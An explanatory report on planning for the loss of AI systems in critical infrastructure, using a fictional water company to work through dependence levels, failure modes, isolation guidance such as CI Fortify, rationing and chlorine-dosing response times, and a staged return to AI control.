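# Running critical infrastructure without its AI systems: fallback, redundancy and mitigation plans, and how to test them each year

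## Where AI sits in infrastructure and how it can be lost

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, hospitals and transport, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Public and private operators have used computers to control physical equipment for decades, mostly through conventional automation, which follows fixed rules written by engineers. More recently they have added artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning, which derives its behaviour from past data. AI forecasts demand, recommends actions to staff and, in some places, helps control equipment.

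A company that relies on AI in this way needs a plan for when the AI fails, someone switches it off, or staff can no longer trust it. A credible plan consists of a fallback mechanism, a redundancy plan and a mitigation plan. There is little public evidence about losing AI, and the best-documented cases concern losses of ordinary automation.

A fictional water company supplies 300,000 customers through 120 pumping stations and reservoirs, and uses AI to set pumping schedules and disinfectant doses. If the company lost the AI, the effects would depend on where the software sits and how the rest of the system uses its output.

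### The layers of a control system

Engineers commonly describe industrial control with the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the machinery up to the office. The lower levels make up operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies, gives examples of AI use at each level.

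| Level | What is there | Example of AI use | In the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Sensor readings supply the data that train the models | Level gauges, chlorine sensors, pumps |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | A compact model spots faults on the spot | The controller that starts a pump when a reservoir runs low |
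| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for watching and commanding equipment | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff | The control room's SCADA system |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and planning for the whole operation | A model predicts maintenance needs or recommends actions | The AI that sets schedules and doses |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents improve workflows | Billing, purchasing, reports |

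SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software that control room operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. The water company's AI reads measurements from the sensors, works out a schedule, and sends it through SCADA to the controllers, which run the pumps. A break in any of those links cuts the AI off, even if the AI itself is working. A small model inside a level 1 controller would keep running through most such breaks.

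The level describes the software's place in the chain of control, not its physical location. The company's AI may well run in its vendor's data centre, several hundred kilometres from the nearest pump.

### Four degrees of dependence

How badly losing the AI will affect the company depends less on the level than on whether a person reads the AI's output, approves it, or never sees it.

Suppose first that the AI only forecasts tomorrow's water demand, and a planner uses the forecast to schedule pumping. If the forecast stops arriving, the planner can take the figures for the same weekday last week and add a margin. The company buys some electricity at more expensive hours, but customers don't notice any change.

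An advisory AI recommends an action, such as starting the pumps at a certain station at two in the morning, and a person accepts or rejects it. If the AI is lost, the person has the same screens and authority as before, but no recommendation. This is a small loss if the person was still making the decisions. But if they have approved every recommendation for three years, the AI has mostly been in control in practice, and the company may discover this only on the day the AI is lost.

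The water company's AI normally sets targets for conventional automation, such as pumping 200 cubic metres an hour into a certain reservoir overnight, and a controller's fixed rules run the pumps to match. When this AI stops, nothing visible happens, because the controllers keep using the last target they received, which slowly becomes out of date. Suppose the AI stops at 06:00, when the reservoir holds 3,000 cubic metres above its permitted minimum. Morning demand draws 700 cubic metres an hour while 200 still flow in, so the reservoir loses 500 an hour and reaches the minimum at noon. In general, the time available is the usable volume divided by the difference between outflow and inflow. A disinfectant target stays right for as long as the river water stays the same, but may be wrong within hours of a storm that washes in organic matter, which uses up chlorine.

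An AI that commands equipment directly, for example by starting and stopping pumps, does so without a fixed-rule controller choosing the action. If the AI is lost, each machine stops receiving instructions and does whatever engineers programmed it to do when none arrive. Many will stop. This is often a safe state, meaning the equipment can be left that way without causing harm, but a stopped pump delivers no water. The time available to respond can shrink from hours to minutes. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

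One product can operate at several of these degrees at once. The water company's AI forecasts demand to set its targets, and it may also show staff a list of suggested repairs. A plan therefore needs a separate entry for each function, because a single entry for "the AI system" would not distinguish a missing repair list from an outdated chlorine dose.

### How far AI has entered the control room

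The electricity industry has documented its use of AI better than most industries, and the record shows that it uses AI far more to forecast and advise than to control. In *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, written for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, Marot, Bessa and colleagues reported a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them from organisations that run power systems. The survey was conducted in late 2022 and early 2023, so it is now dated. The group used the survey and case studies to choose five mature uses to examine: renewable energy forecasting, grid security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection, and management of congested lines. All five can fit into a control room operator's daily work.

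The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in use by August 2025, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for large customers whose demand can vary. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. If a tool stopped, its last short forecast would run out after two hours, but its last weekly forecast would still be of some use on the third day.

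ERCOT listed emergency advice to control-room staff, such as when to cut off some customers to save the grid, only as a potential use, along with machine learning to speed up real-time optimisation. It attributed slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done, and also listed limited staff training and security standards that restrict cloud computing. Another obstacle it listed is that data nobody had treated as sensitive may need new security and redundancy once people base critical decisions on it. A company can therefore become more dependent on a forecast without installing anything, because its staff come to trust it.

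Most suppliers already sell some form of AI, but a working group of them, convened by the International Society of Automation, proposed a "bright line" in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Under the proposal, generative AI, which produces text and other new content, should not act on its own in control systems where failure has grave consequences, and a person should make the final decision. The group argued that such a model can respond differently to the same input, which defeats the usual methods of proving that a control system is safe. The proposal is not binding. It also allows machine learning whose behaviour engineers can verify, so it does not rule out letting AI control equipment.

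In 2026 AI spread further, largely in the same kinds of work. Santee Cooper, a state-owned US utility, was planning to use AI for weather and load forecasts in a partnership with Google, according to Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026). Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities were already using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable output was holding back wider deployment. Public money is still helping to bring AI towards the control room. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds tools to support grid staff in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

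It is harder to tell where AI agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own, are used. The allied agencies' examples put them on business networks, and the uses that utilities and regulators named in 2026 do not include an agent controlling pumps or circuit breakers. That is only weak evidence that no such agents exist. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered companies to report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model each use involves, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order suggests that the regulator does not know about every use. Some companies may not either, since certain industrial devices now come with AI built in.

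### Six ways to lose it

The simplest way to lose an AI system is a crash, in which the program stops or its server fails. A well-built control system detects this when the AI's regular signal, called a heartbeat, stops arriving. A cloud or network outage looks much the same from the control room, although the AI may still be running normally. The outage may also cut off other resources that staff would want at that moment, such as remote access or the vendor's help desk.

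If the vendor drops the product, goes bankrupt or changes its terms, the company may have months of notice. But the loss is permanent, and a fallback meant to keep the service running for a weekend will not keep it running for a year. If the company or an authority shuts the system down deliberately, they may be able to choose a good time. The water company, for example, would wait until its reservoirs were full.

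If attackers compromise the AI, it still runs and produces schedules, but staff have to treat it as lost and doubt the data and the neighbouring computers as well. A company can also lose the use of its AI through an attack that never touches the AI. If the company responds with isolation, meaning that it deliberately cuts its operational technology off from outside networks while the service continues, that technology can no longer reach an AI in the vendor's cloud.

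The remaining way to lose an AI system is for it to produce wrong output that nobody notices. Models drift, or lose accuracy, as conditions move away from the data that trained them, for example when a new housing estate changes the pattern of demand. An accurate model can also produce wrong output from bad data. Suppose a fouled chlorine sensor in the water company reads too high, so the AI lowers the dose of disinfectant. The control room's screen uses the same sensor, so the staff see a normal value and a seemingly sensible response. The first sign of the error may be a laboratory sample the next day.

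An AI system that keeps running but gives wrong outputs is the hardest loss to plan for, because operators get no signal that they need the fallback. Heartbeat checks only detect a system that has stopped responding, and alarm limits catch absurd values but miss plausible wrong ones. Ordinary automation has the same weakness. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to faulty input data, and its rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months. A wrong chlorine dose would cause harm much sooner than those pricing errors.

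A more sensitive detector is of limited help when errors are rare, because most of its alarms will be false. For example, the water company might check the AI's output every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the output might be wrong in ten of those checks. A detector that catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good hours will give nine true alarms and about 88 false ones. Only one alarm in eleven is real, and staff who have stopped using a working AI ten times because of false alarms will hesitate to do so again. Afterwards the company may be unable to establish how long the output had been wrong. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

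### The three parts of a plan

The fallback mechanism transfers control from the AI to conventional automation or to people. In the water company, it might be a switch in SCADA that replaces the AI's targets with fixed ones, together with a rule about who may use it. The redundancy plan provides the equipment, software and people that can do the AI's work in its place. For the water company, these are the fixed targets, a computer on site to hold them, and enough staff on each shift who can set a dose. The mitigation plan limits harm while the service runs at reduced quality or capacity. A Montana bill on AI in critical infrastructure named all three together. They are of little use separately, because the switch needs a substitute to transfer control to, and even an excellent substitute doesn't help if it takes a day to connect.

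The total time it takes to notice the loss, switch to the substitute and have it take effect must be shorter than the time the system can spare. The reservoir in the example could spare six hours. If the staff notice at 07:00, they have five hours left and can work calmly. If they notice at 11:30, even a perfect switch may come too late, and the mitigation plan has to cover the customers at the top of the hill, who are about to lose their water. When the AI's output is wrong, noticing the problem can by itself take longer than the system can spare.

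The six hours depended on the reservoir's permitted minimum, which somebody had to choose. Similarly, the company has to state its minimum service level, which is the least output or quality it must deliver without the AI. Until it does, it cannot say how capable the substitute has to be or how fast the switch to it must be.

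## The mitigation plan: which services continue, for whom and for how long

A mitigation plan starts from the minimum service level, because most of the plan's other details depend on it, including how much chlorine a water company stores and which districts may get less water. Governments preparing for cyberattacks have recently published detailed guidance on setting this level. They ask companies to keep a service running after cutting every outside connection, and a company that can do that can also manage without an AI hosted elsewhere.

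The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, introduced the CI Fortify guidance in October 2025 (CI stands for critical infrastructure). It asked companies to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while critical services continue. CISA launched an American version in May 2026, which aims for plans that "allow for safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and foreign partner agencies published detailed instructions in *CI Fortify* (2026), which mentions only "an extended period". The Australian agency gave no calculation for the three months, so it is best to treat the figure as a planning target.

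Under CISA's version, companies should assume that outside connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their operational technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The guidance is not binding. But a company that follows it has also prepared, at least for the first few months, for most ways of losing an AI, such as a crash or a vendor's bankruptcy, though not for wrong output that nobody notices.

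### Vital systems, priority customers and a number

The Australian guide begins with the minimum set of systems and networks that the service needs. For the water company, these include the pumps and their controllers, chlorine dosing equipment, sensors and probably SCADA. The list excludes billing and should also exclude the AI. If the engineers find that they cannot leave the AI off, the company has no working substitute for it, and rationing will not make up for that.

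Next the company names its critical customers, such as hospitals, military sites and other essential services, and sets a delivery target based on their needs. The target has to be a quantity, such as megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day. CISA puts customers and the target before equipment, which is more logical because delivering 60,000 cubic metres a day may require different equipment from delivering 75,000. In practice a company will probably go through both steps twice.

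Some industries can favour particular customers more easily than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can choose one load or cargo over another, whereas water systems aren't necessarily designed to do so outside recovery periods. If a hospital shares a long water main with 2,000 homes, the water company can supply the hospital only by keeping the main under pressure, which supplies the homes too. The company therefore has to rank whole districts, based on who lives and works in each.

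The water company also needs to know which households cannot wait. British water suppliers keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, and the UK government's *Water supply interruptions or outages* advises eligible people to join it. If the water company keeps such a register in its billing system, isolating that system may leave control room staff without the list when they need it. A printed copy solves this, provided somebody replaces it regularly.

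Most published minimums for water apply to people whose tap supply has already failed, so they are poorly suited as the target for a mitigation plan. Anglian Water, an English supplier, promises in *Alternative water supplies* to provide other supplies within 24 hours, with at least 10 litres per person per day, rising to 20 litres if the problem lasts more than 120 hours. South Africa's *Regulations Relating to Compulsory National Standards and Measures to Conserve Water*, published on acts.co.za, also require at least 10 litres after 24 hours, plus sanitation. The UK Health Security Agency's *Minimum water requirements*, a summary of research up to June 2023, found recommendations of 15 to 20 litres per person per day and, for hospitals, 40 to 60 litres per inpatient, but rated the evidence behind them as poor.

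A person might normally use 150 litres of water a day at home, so 20 litres is an emergency ration. The water company needs one target for the piped service it intends to maintain and another for people who have lost their piped supply.

### Connections and hidden dependencies

Once the company knows what it must keep running, it lists every connection between those systems and anything else. The Australian guide names office systems, vendors' remote access, the internet, cloud services and the control systems of other companies. For each connection, the company records who owns it, what information it carries, how soon it must be restored after a failure and how much data the company can afford to lose. It also keeps emergency contacts for whoever is at the other end. The company then groups systems that are equally important and face similar threats into zones, so that it can cut connections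 at the boundaries between them.

AI built into equipment can create outside connections that companies may overlook when they list their AI systems. CISA and its partners warned that the AI in some industrial devices may need the internet to work, and advised companies to ask vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. A pump controller with such a feature belongs on the map even if the company didn't buy it for the AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's newer guidance also encourages companies to ask vendors about communications dependencies and ways round them.

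The connections most likely to spoil an isolation are to services so basic that they were left off the network diagram. If SCADA checks passwords against the head office's login server, control-room staff who log out after the cut may be unable to log back in. Without a name server, which translates computers' names into network addresses, the control room may be unable to find a controller that is still working. Computers that take the time from an outside clock drift apart once they lose it, so alarms from two pumping stations can appear in the wrong order. SCADA's software and the backups that staff would use to rebuild it may also be stored on the same disks as the payroll.

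Many of these faults take time to appear. Computers often keep temporary copies of addresses and login details and work normally until the copies expire, so an isolation that looks successful in the first hour can fail on the third day.

The Australian guide's solution is to give operational technology its own local versions of these services. The guide also distinguishes isolation from separation. Separated networks share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, and a company that hasn't separated its networks will struggle to isolate them.

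According to the guide, complete isolation may be impractical for a company with many scattered sites. The water company reaches its 120 stations and reservoirs partly through a telephone company's network. It can protect that traffic with dedicated encryption devices, but they don't help if the network fails. CISA's goal goes further and includes disconnecting from outside telecommunications equipment. To meet it, the company would have to run each site on its local controller for a time and send someone out to read the gauges.

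### Isolation in five steps

Cutting everything at once is disruptive, so the Australian guide recommends cutting gradually, with the triggers for each step agreed in advance. Its example is a five-step plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. The same steps would affect the water company roughly as follows.

| Step in the Australian example | What the water company would lose |
|---|---|
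| 1. Stop remote workers reaching operational technology | Engineers on call cannot log in from home, and the AI vendor's support staff may lose access too |
| 2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises | Planners cannot change schedules from their office desks |
| 3. Cut all connections between operational technology and other networks | The cloud-hosted AI, weather forecasts, electricity prices and office records |
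| 4. Cut less important links to other companies' operational technology | Live readings from a neighbouring company that sells it water |
| 5. Isolate operational technology and vital systems completely | Every remaining outside link |

The AI in the vendor's cloud becomes unavailable by the third step. CI Fortify is not specifically about AI, but a plan that follows it has to assume operation without any AI outside the isolated network. The company would lose the weather forecast at the same time as the AI, and would have lost remote help from its engineers two steps earlier. A plan that assumes an otherwise normal day without the AI is too optimistic for this case.

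Moving the AI onto a computer inside the isolated network helps only if its inputs are there too. Without a new weather forecast, a local AI may stop, or it may use yesterday's forecast and produce a plausible but poor schedule. The software may also need to contact a licensing server. Crowell & Moring listed such servers among the dependencies that CISA wants companies to find, because they can also block recovery.

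A data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, could partly solve this problem. The water company could send readings out to the cloud AI while blocking anything from coming back, and an employee could receive the schedule by telephone and type it into SCADA. This might be reasonable if the company isolated itself because of a general threat, but if it suspected the vendor, using the vendor's schedule would defeat the purpose of isolation. The Australian agency advises companies to get expert help with data diodes, since a badly installed one can disrupt the equipment it is meant to protect.

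Isolation in steps has one advantage over a crash because the company can prepare for it. The company knows that the third step will remove the AI, so it can fill its reservoirs first.

### Restoring a grid without SCADA

The electricity industry has studied how to restart a grid after a blackout without SCADA, a harder problem than losing an AI. Staff of FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, reported on it in 2017 together with NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The study covers ordinary automation, so it is only indirectly relevant to AI.

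Eight companies took part voluntarily. The study team had approached them partly because they had large responsibilities, knew the subject well and had experience of blackouts or severe weather. They were probably better prepared than average.

The team asked each company to imagine a blackout combined with one of several other losses. In the mildest scenario, SCADA worked but some of the devices that report from substations did not. In another, a slow restart had drained the batteries at many substations, so most of the reports stopped. In others, SCADA or the energy management system (the software that analyses the state of the grid) was completely unavailable. In the remaining scenarios, companies lost the data link between control centres or the control system of a generator needed for the restart.

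All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. The early steps depend little on SCADA because certain generators can start without grid power, plant staff control the frequency, and the control room gives instructions by voice. Most of the difficulties the study found were in the arrangements around this process.

Communications came under more strain because people had to report by voice what SCADA would have shown. All eight companies had alternatives to their normal telephones, but they expected mobile networks to be overloaded in a large emergency. Those with satellite phones worried about limited capacity and speech delays. Losing communications could also cause the loss of SCADA, since its screens are of little use when no readings arrive. Several companies preferred to own their backup systems so that they did not depend on someone else during a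 crisis.

The companies also needed many more people in the field, first to operate switches and then to stay at substations and read meters. Some planned to use line crews and construction staff, who don't normally do this work and need refresher training. Most companies expected trouble getting people through traffic, and one had arranged for helicopters. Some assigned staff in the control room to keep a paper map of the grid up to date with coloured pins.

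Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight companies thought a full restoration might take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. Some had installed generators at their most important substations. One company pointed out that a contract for priority fuel deliveries is useless if the pump that fills the delivery truck has no electricity, or if the truck is stuck behind an electric garage door.

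While a company is connecting small areas of the grid one at a time, it can use past studies, spreadsheets and simulations that staff update by hand. Once the areas join up, it needs software that continuously estimates the state of the whole grid, which depends on live data from SCADA. Similarly, the water company's staff could probably schedule ten pumping stations on paper without its AI, but coordinating 120 of them for weeks is much harder.

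The evidence for the main finding is limited. The team read documents, held discussions and visited every company, but it did not test each company's ability to restart its grid without SCADA. Most of the eight had not included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. The few that had done so found practical gaps, such as the need for security escorts for field staff and better forms for recording meter readings. The study therefore shows that eight experienced companies had plausible plans and believed in them, but not how long the plans would take to carry out in a real emergency.

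### The water company's plan in numbers

The water company can test its plan on paper first. The following figures are assumptions for the example, because demand and storage vary greatly between companies.

If each of the 300,000 customers is one person using 150 litres a day at home, households use 45,000 cubic metres a day. Businesses and public buildings use another 15,000, and 15,000 leak from the pipes. Daily demand is then 75,000 cubic metres, or an average of 3,125 an hour. The reservoirs can hold one day's demand above their permitted minimum.

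The AI predicts demand well, so the company lets storage fall to 40% before refilling the reservoirs with cheap electricity at night. That leaves 30,000 cubic metres, or 9.6 hours of average demand. Without the AI, the company would keep storage above 70%, which is 52,500 cubic metres or 16.8 hours. The extra seven hours compensate for less accurate forecasts and slower reactions. But the company has to pump more when electricity is expensive, and the water spends longer in the reservoirs, where chlorine gradually weakens.

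The company needs a day and a half to widen this margin by raising storage from 40% to 70%, because it can treat and pump at most 90,000 cubic metres a day, only 15,000 more than customers use. It can schedule that time before a planned isolation, but after a sudden crash it has to operate with less stored water than it wants until it catches up. Bad weather can also remove all the spare capacity. During the freeze and thaw of 2022, burst pipes drained storage in England and Wales, and in some cases demand exceeded the rate at which companies could refill it, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *2022 Freeze Thaw* (2023). A cautious company would therefore raise its margin before a forecast thaw, whether or not its AI was working.

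If only the AI is missing, the company should not need to ration water. Conventional automation still runs the pumps, and the cost is mainly a higher electricity bill. Isolation is more serious. If staff have to run some stations by hand and the company can deliver only 65,000 cubic metres a day, normal demand would shrink storage by 10,000 cubic metres a day, and storage would reach the permitted minimum in just over five days. (Whether the company has enough staff to deliver even 65,000 is a separate calculation.) The company therefore agrees on an order of rationing in advance.

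| When storage falls to | Action | Expected daily saving (cubic metres) | Daily demand afterwards (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Large industrial users cut back under existing contracts | 6,000 | 69,000 |
| 55% | Hosepipe ban and public appeal | 5,000 | 64,000 |
| 45% | Lower pressure at night, which reduces leaks | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| 25% | Shut off districts in turn, sparing those with hospitals | Varies | Below 60,000 |

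Starting at 70%, storage would fall to 65% in nine hours and to 55% about two days later. By then the first two measures would have cut demand to 64,000 cubic metres, slightly less than the company can deliver, and the reservoirs would begin to refill. The company could continue like this for as long as its staff and supplies lasted. Over several months, the balance between daily supply and daily demand matters much more than the size of the reservoirs.

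The saving from the public appeal is the least certain figure in the table, because residents can ignore the appeal. If it saved only half the expected amount, demand would stay at 66,500 and storage would fall by 1,500 a day. The company would have five more days before it had to lower the pressure at night. Shutting off districts comes last because dirty water can enter leaking pipes when the pressure drops, and residents may then have to boil their water even after the supply returns.

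The company can now set its minimum service level at 60,000 cubic metres a day through the pipes, with pressure in every district, chlorine within its limits and no interruption to hospitals. It promises anyone whose taps run dry 10 litres a day within 24 hours and 20 litres a day after five days.

Tankers can keep that promise only on a small scale. A hilltop district with 6,000 people needs 60 cubic metres a day at first, which is three loads for a tanker that holds 20. A hospital with 500 inpatients needs up to 30 cubic metres a day, not counting laundry. Supplying all 300,000 customers would take 150 loads a day, and 300 after the fifth day. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on Alternative Supply Operations* (2026) advises companies to list filling points, places for temporary tanks and distribution points for bottled water in advance, and to practise using them. It warns that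 filling tankers can leave the network that supplies them short of water. Companies can borrow equipment from one another, but the inspectorate does not accept this as a way to fill gaps in planning, and neighbours may need their tankers in the same emergency.

Chlorine may run out before anything else. If the AI adjusts the dose to suit the water and averages 1.5 grams per cubic metre, the company needs about 113 kilograms a day at normal demand. A fixed dose has to allow for worse water, so it might be 2 grams per cubic metre, or 150 kilograms a day. A stock of 4,500 kilograms would then last 30 days instead of 40. Meeting the Australian target of three months at the fixed dose would take 13,500 kilograms.

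Sodium hypochlorite, a common liquid form of chlorine, weakens in storage, so tripling the stock wouldn't be enough. The inspectorate advises cool storage and batch rotation for the supply used to disinfect tankers. The water company would need regular deliveries as well as a larger store. In a widespread crisis, according to the Australian guide, it would have to compete with other companies for chemicals, fuel, vendors and emergency specialists. The guide recommends checking beforehand that contracts actually give priority. The water company should also be able to place an order without its purchasing software, because isolation would cut that software off from the control room.

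### Returning to AI control

When the AI becomes available again, operators will be under pressure to switch it on immediately, because the wider margins cost money and the staff are tired. But the system may have changed in the meantime, and the AI's records will have a gap.

The company first has to confirm that the cause of the loss is gone. After an attack, that may mean rebuilding computers from offline backups that staff know to be clean. Isolation also creates risks, because systems miss security updates and staff may carry data across on memory sticks that can bring in malicious software. Some companies in the FERC study said they might keep restored parts of the grid separate if they could not tell whether the cause of a cyber incident was fixed, to avoid another wide blackout. The water company can take similar care by reconnecting the AI without letting it send commands. This also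 prevents it from delivering old targets queued since the day of the cut.

Staff then reconcile the records. For weeks they may have written reservoir levels on paper, moved valves by hand and changed doses without entering any of this in the database. They have to add each reading and change to the AI's data with the correct time, or the AI will plan using outdated information about the network. They also need to label missing readings clearly, because some programs would otherwise treat a gap as zero.

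Rationing leaves a subtler error in the data. A model that uses the previous month's demand would forecast 64,000 cubic metres a day, because that is what customers used under the restrictions. If demand returns to 75,000 once the company lifts them, the forecast for the first day would be 11,000 cubic metres too low. That is more than a third of the water in storage if the company has already gone back to its 40% margin. Staff should mark the rationed days in the data so that the model does not treat them as normal demand.

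If an AI goes offline in August and returns in November, the water will also be colder and demand will be different, and the company may have replaced pumps. Any of these changes can make the model less accurate. CISA and its partners advise companies to test AI away from the working system before using it there. The water company can give the AI the readings from the isolation period and compare its forecasts with what happened. It cannot fully check the AI's schedules this way, because nobody knows what the reservoir levels would have been if staff had followed them.

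The company can then return control to the AI in stages. For the first week, the AI produces schedules that staff compare with their own but do not use. In the second week, staff may accept its recommendations one at a time. After that, the AI sets targets for ten sites, then 40, then all 120. A week is a sensible minimum for each stage because demand differs between weekdays and weekends, although CISA's guidance does not specify a length. The company should return chlorine dosing to the AI later than pumping, preferably after the AI has made good recommendations during a storm.

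Before the first stage, the water company also sets thresholds for returning control to systems without AI, as CISA and its partners recommend. One threshold might be a demand forecast that is wrong by more than 10% on two days in a week. The company keeps the wider storage margin until the AI has run every site for a month, because a bad schedule does much less harm when the reservoirs are 70% full.

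## The fallback mechanism: switching from AI to simpler control

Every measure in the mitigation plan assumes that the AI no longer controls anything. Getting to that point takes four steps. The company has to detect that the AI is absent or wrong, decide to stop using it, transfer control to conventional automation or to people, and steady the process until it is back within its normal limits. Each step takes time, and the mechanism works only if

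detection + decision + transfer + steadying < time before harm.

Engineers call the time before harm the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that follows if no protection acts. It therefore starts when the AI goes wrong, which may be long before anybody notices. For automatic protection, the international safety standard IEC 61508, quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, requires the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state to be shorter than the process safety time. Many engineers want a larger margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half of the time available. That fraction seems to be a cautious judgement rather than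 a calculated limit.

### A wrong chlorine dose, minute by minute

Suppose the water company normally doses 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The river water uses up 0.8 almost at once, which leaves 0.7. The water then spends 90 minutes in a contact tank, where the chlorine kills microbes, before it flows to customers. At noon the AI's chlorine sensor starts to read 0.6 too high. The AI lowers the dose to 0.9, which brings the reading back to 0.7, but the water contains only 0.1.

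Under US rules, set out in eCFR's *Disinfection* (the online federal code), the chlorine in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The company needs a stricter limit for its time before harm, because poorly disinfected water would reach homes well before four hours were up. The company can last correct the water at the outlet of the contact tank, which has a second dosing point and a valve that can send water to waste. The time before harm therefore ends there, at 90 minutes.

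The company also has an independent chlorine sensor, which the AI does not use, ten minutes' flow beyond the first dosing point.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Water reaches the independent sensor in 10 minutes. The sensor reports every 5 minutes, and three low readings in a row raise an alarm | Up to 25 | 12:25 |
| Decision | The shift supervisor compares the two sensors and orders the switch | 10 | 12:35 |
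| Transfer | SCADA replaces the AI's dose with a fixed 2 milligrams per litre | 2 | 12:37 |
| Steadying | Staff start the dosing point at the outlet and test the water by hand | 15 | 12:52 |

The total is 52 minutes, which meets the condition but not the rule of thumb. If the control system switched automatically after the third low reading, the total would fall to 42 minutes and meet both.

Steadying is the easiest step to leave out of the total. Correcting the dose at 12:37 does not change the water that passed the dosing point between noon and then, about 1,900 cubic metres at average flow. That water starts to leave the tank at 13:30, and someone has to add chlorine to it in the tank or send it to waste.

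The company may also have less than 90 minutes. If demand is 50% above average, water crosses the tank in 60 minutes, and some of it arrives sooner because it takes a more direct path. The company should base its calculation on the fastest-moving water at the highest flow. If its only independent sensor were at the outlet, the first low reading would come at 13:30, leaving no time to respond.

Staff can sometimes lengthen the time before harm. When a chlorine feeder failed in Hutchinson, Kansas, in 2022, staff there reduced the flow into the contact basin to keep the water in it longer, and started another feeder. Chlorine returned to its proper level after four hours and 15 minutes, according to Hutch Post's *Hutchinson issued water system violation* (2022), but the city still had to notify customers that it had broken a groundwater rule. Halving the flow in the example would give the water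 company about 180 minutes instead of 90, but would draw down its reservoirs.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

A missing heartbeat signal shows that the AI has stopped. To detect an AI that is still running but wrong, the company can set limits on its output, measure the result with independent sensors, or compare its decisions with those of a simple model.

Limits are the cheapest of these methods. The controller at the treatment works might accept only doses between 0.8 and 2.5 milligrams per litre. It would accept the wrong dose of 0.9, because clean winter water sometimes needs no more than that. A limit on how fast the dose may fall would be more useful. If the AI could lower the dose by only 0.2 an hour, the chlorine in the water would take two and a half hours to drop from 0.7 to 0.2. This would give the other methods time to work, although the limit itself would not detect anything.

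Google let an AI control the cooling of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the AI ran in the cloud and sent new commands every five minutes. The control system in each building checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. A local check like this still works when the cloud software is faulty.

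The limits themselves can be wrong. State of Oregon's *SCADA alarms for treatment plants* shows a high-chlorine alarm that a 2019 survey found set at 20 parts per million, five times the US maximum of 4.0 milligrams per litre given in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024). Someone can change such a setting by accident, and nobody notices until the alarm fails to sound.

An independent sensor catches plausible errors that pass the limits, provided it shares as little as possible with the AI's sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI that predicts its surroundings, warns that a safety filter using the same corrupted data as the AI can fail together with it. Separate wiring also matters, because a correct reading can be corrupted on its way to the controls. At a Scottish reservoir in 2018, the chlorine sensor correctly read 0.7 milligrams per litre, but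 a scaling fault delivered the reading as zero to the dosing control, which then ran the chlorine pumps at 90% of capacity, its permitted maximum. The overdose lasted about 18 hours and may have reached 3.5 milligrams per litre, according to *Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, by Scotland's drinking water regulator (DWQR). The dosing control was conventional automation, but an AI that received the same false zero could have made the same mistake.

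If the independent sensor breaks, the AI should stop controlling the dose until somebody repairs the sensor. US rules let a company replace a failed chlorine monitor with hand samples every four hours for up to five working days, according to eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements*. Sampling every four hours may be enough with a fixed dose and steady water, but it cannot meet a 90-minute limit.

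A simple model can be useful without being as good as the AI. The water company could add its chlorine target of 0.7 grams per cubic metre to the amount the water is using up, which staff measure in the laboratory each morning. The sum is 1.5, so an AI dose of 0.9 would look too low. Another simple model compares the dose with the amount of chlorine leaving the store. At a dose of 1.5 and average flow, the store should lose about 4.7 kilograms an hour. If it loses nothing, no chlorine is reaching the water.

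That check would have helped at another Scottish treatment works in 2021. An air lock stopped the chlorine at 2:45 a.m., but the dosing pump kept running, so the control system did not switch to the other pump. According to DWQR's *Herricks WTW Loss of Disinfection*, the works shut down only at 4:42 a.m., when a sensor at the outlet of the contact tank detected low chlorine. Later samples showed no microbiological failures.

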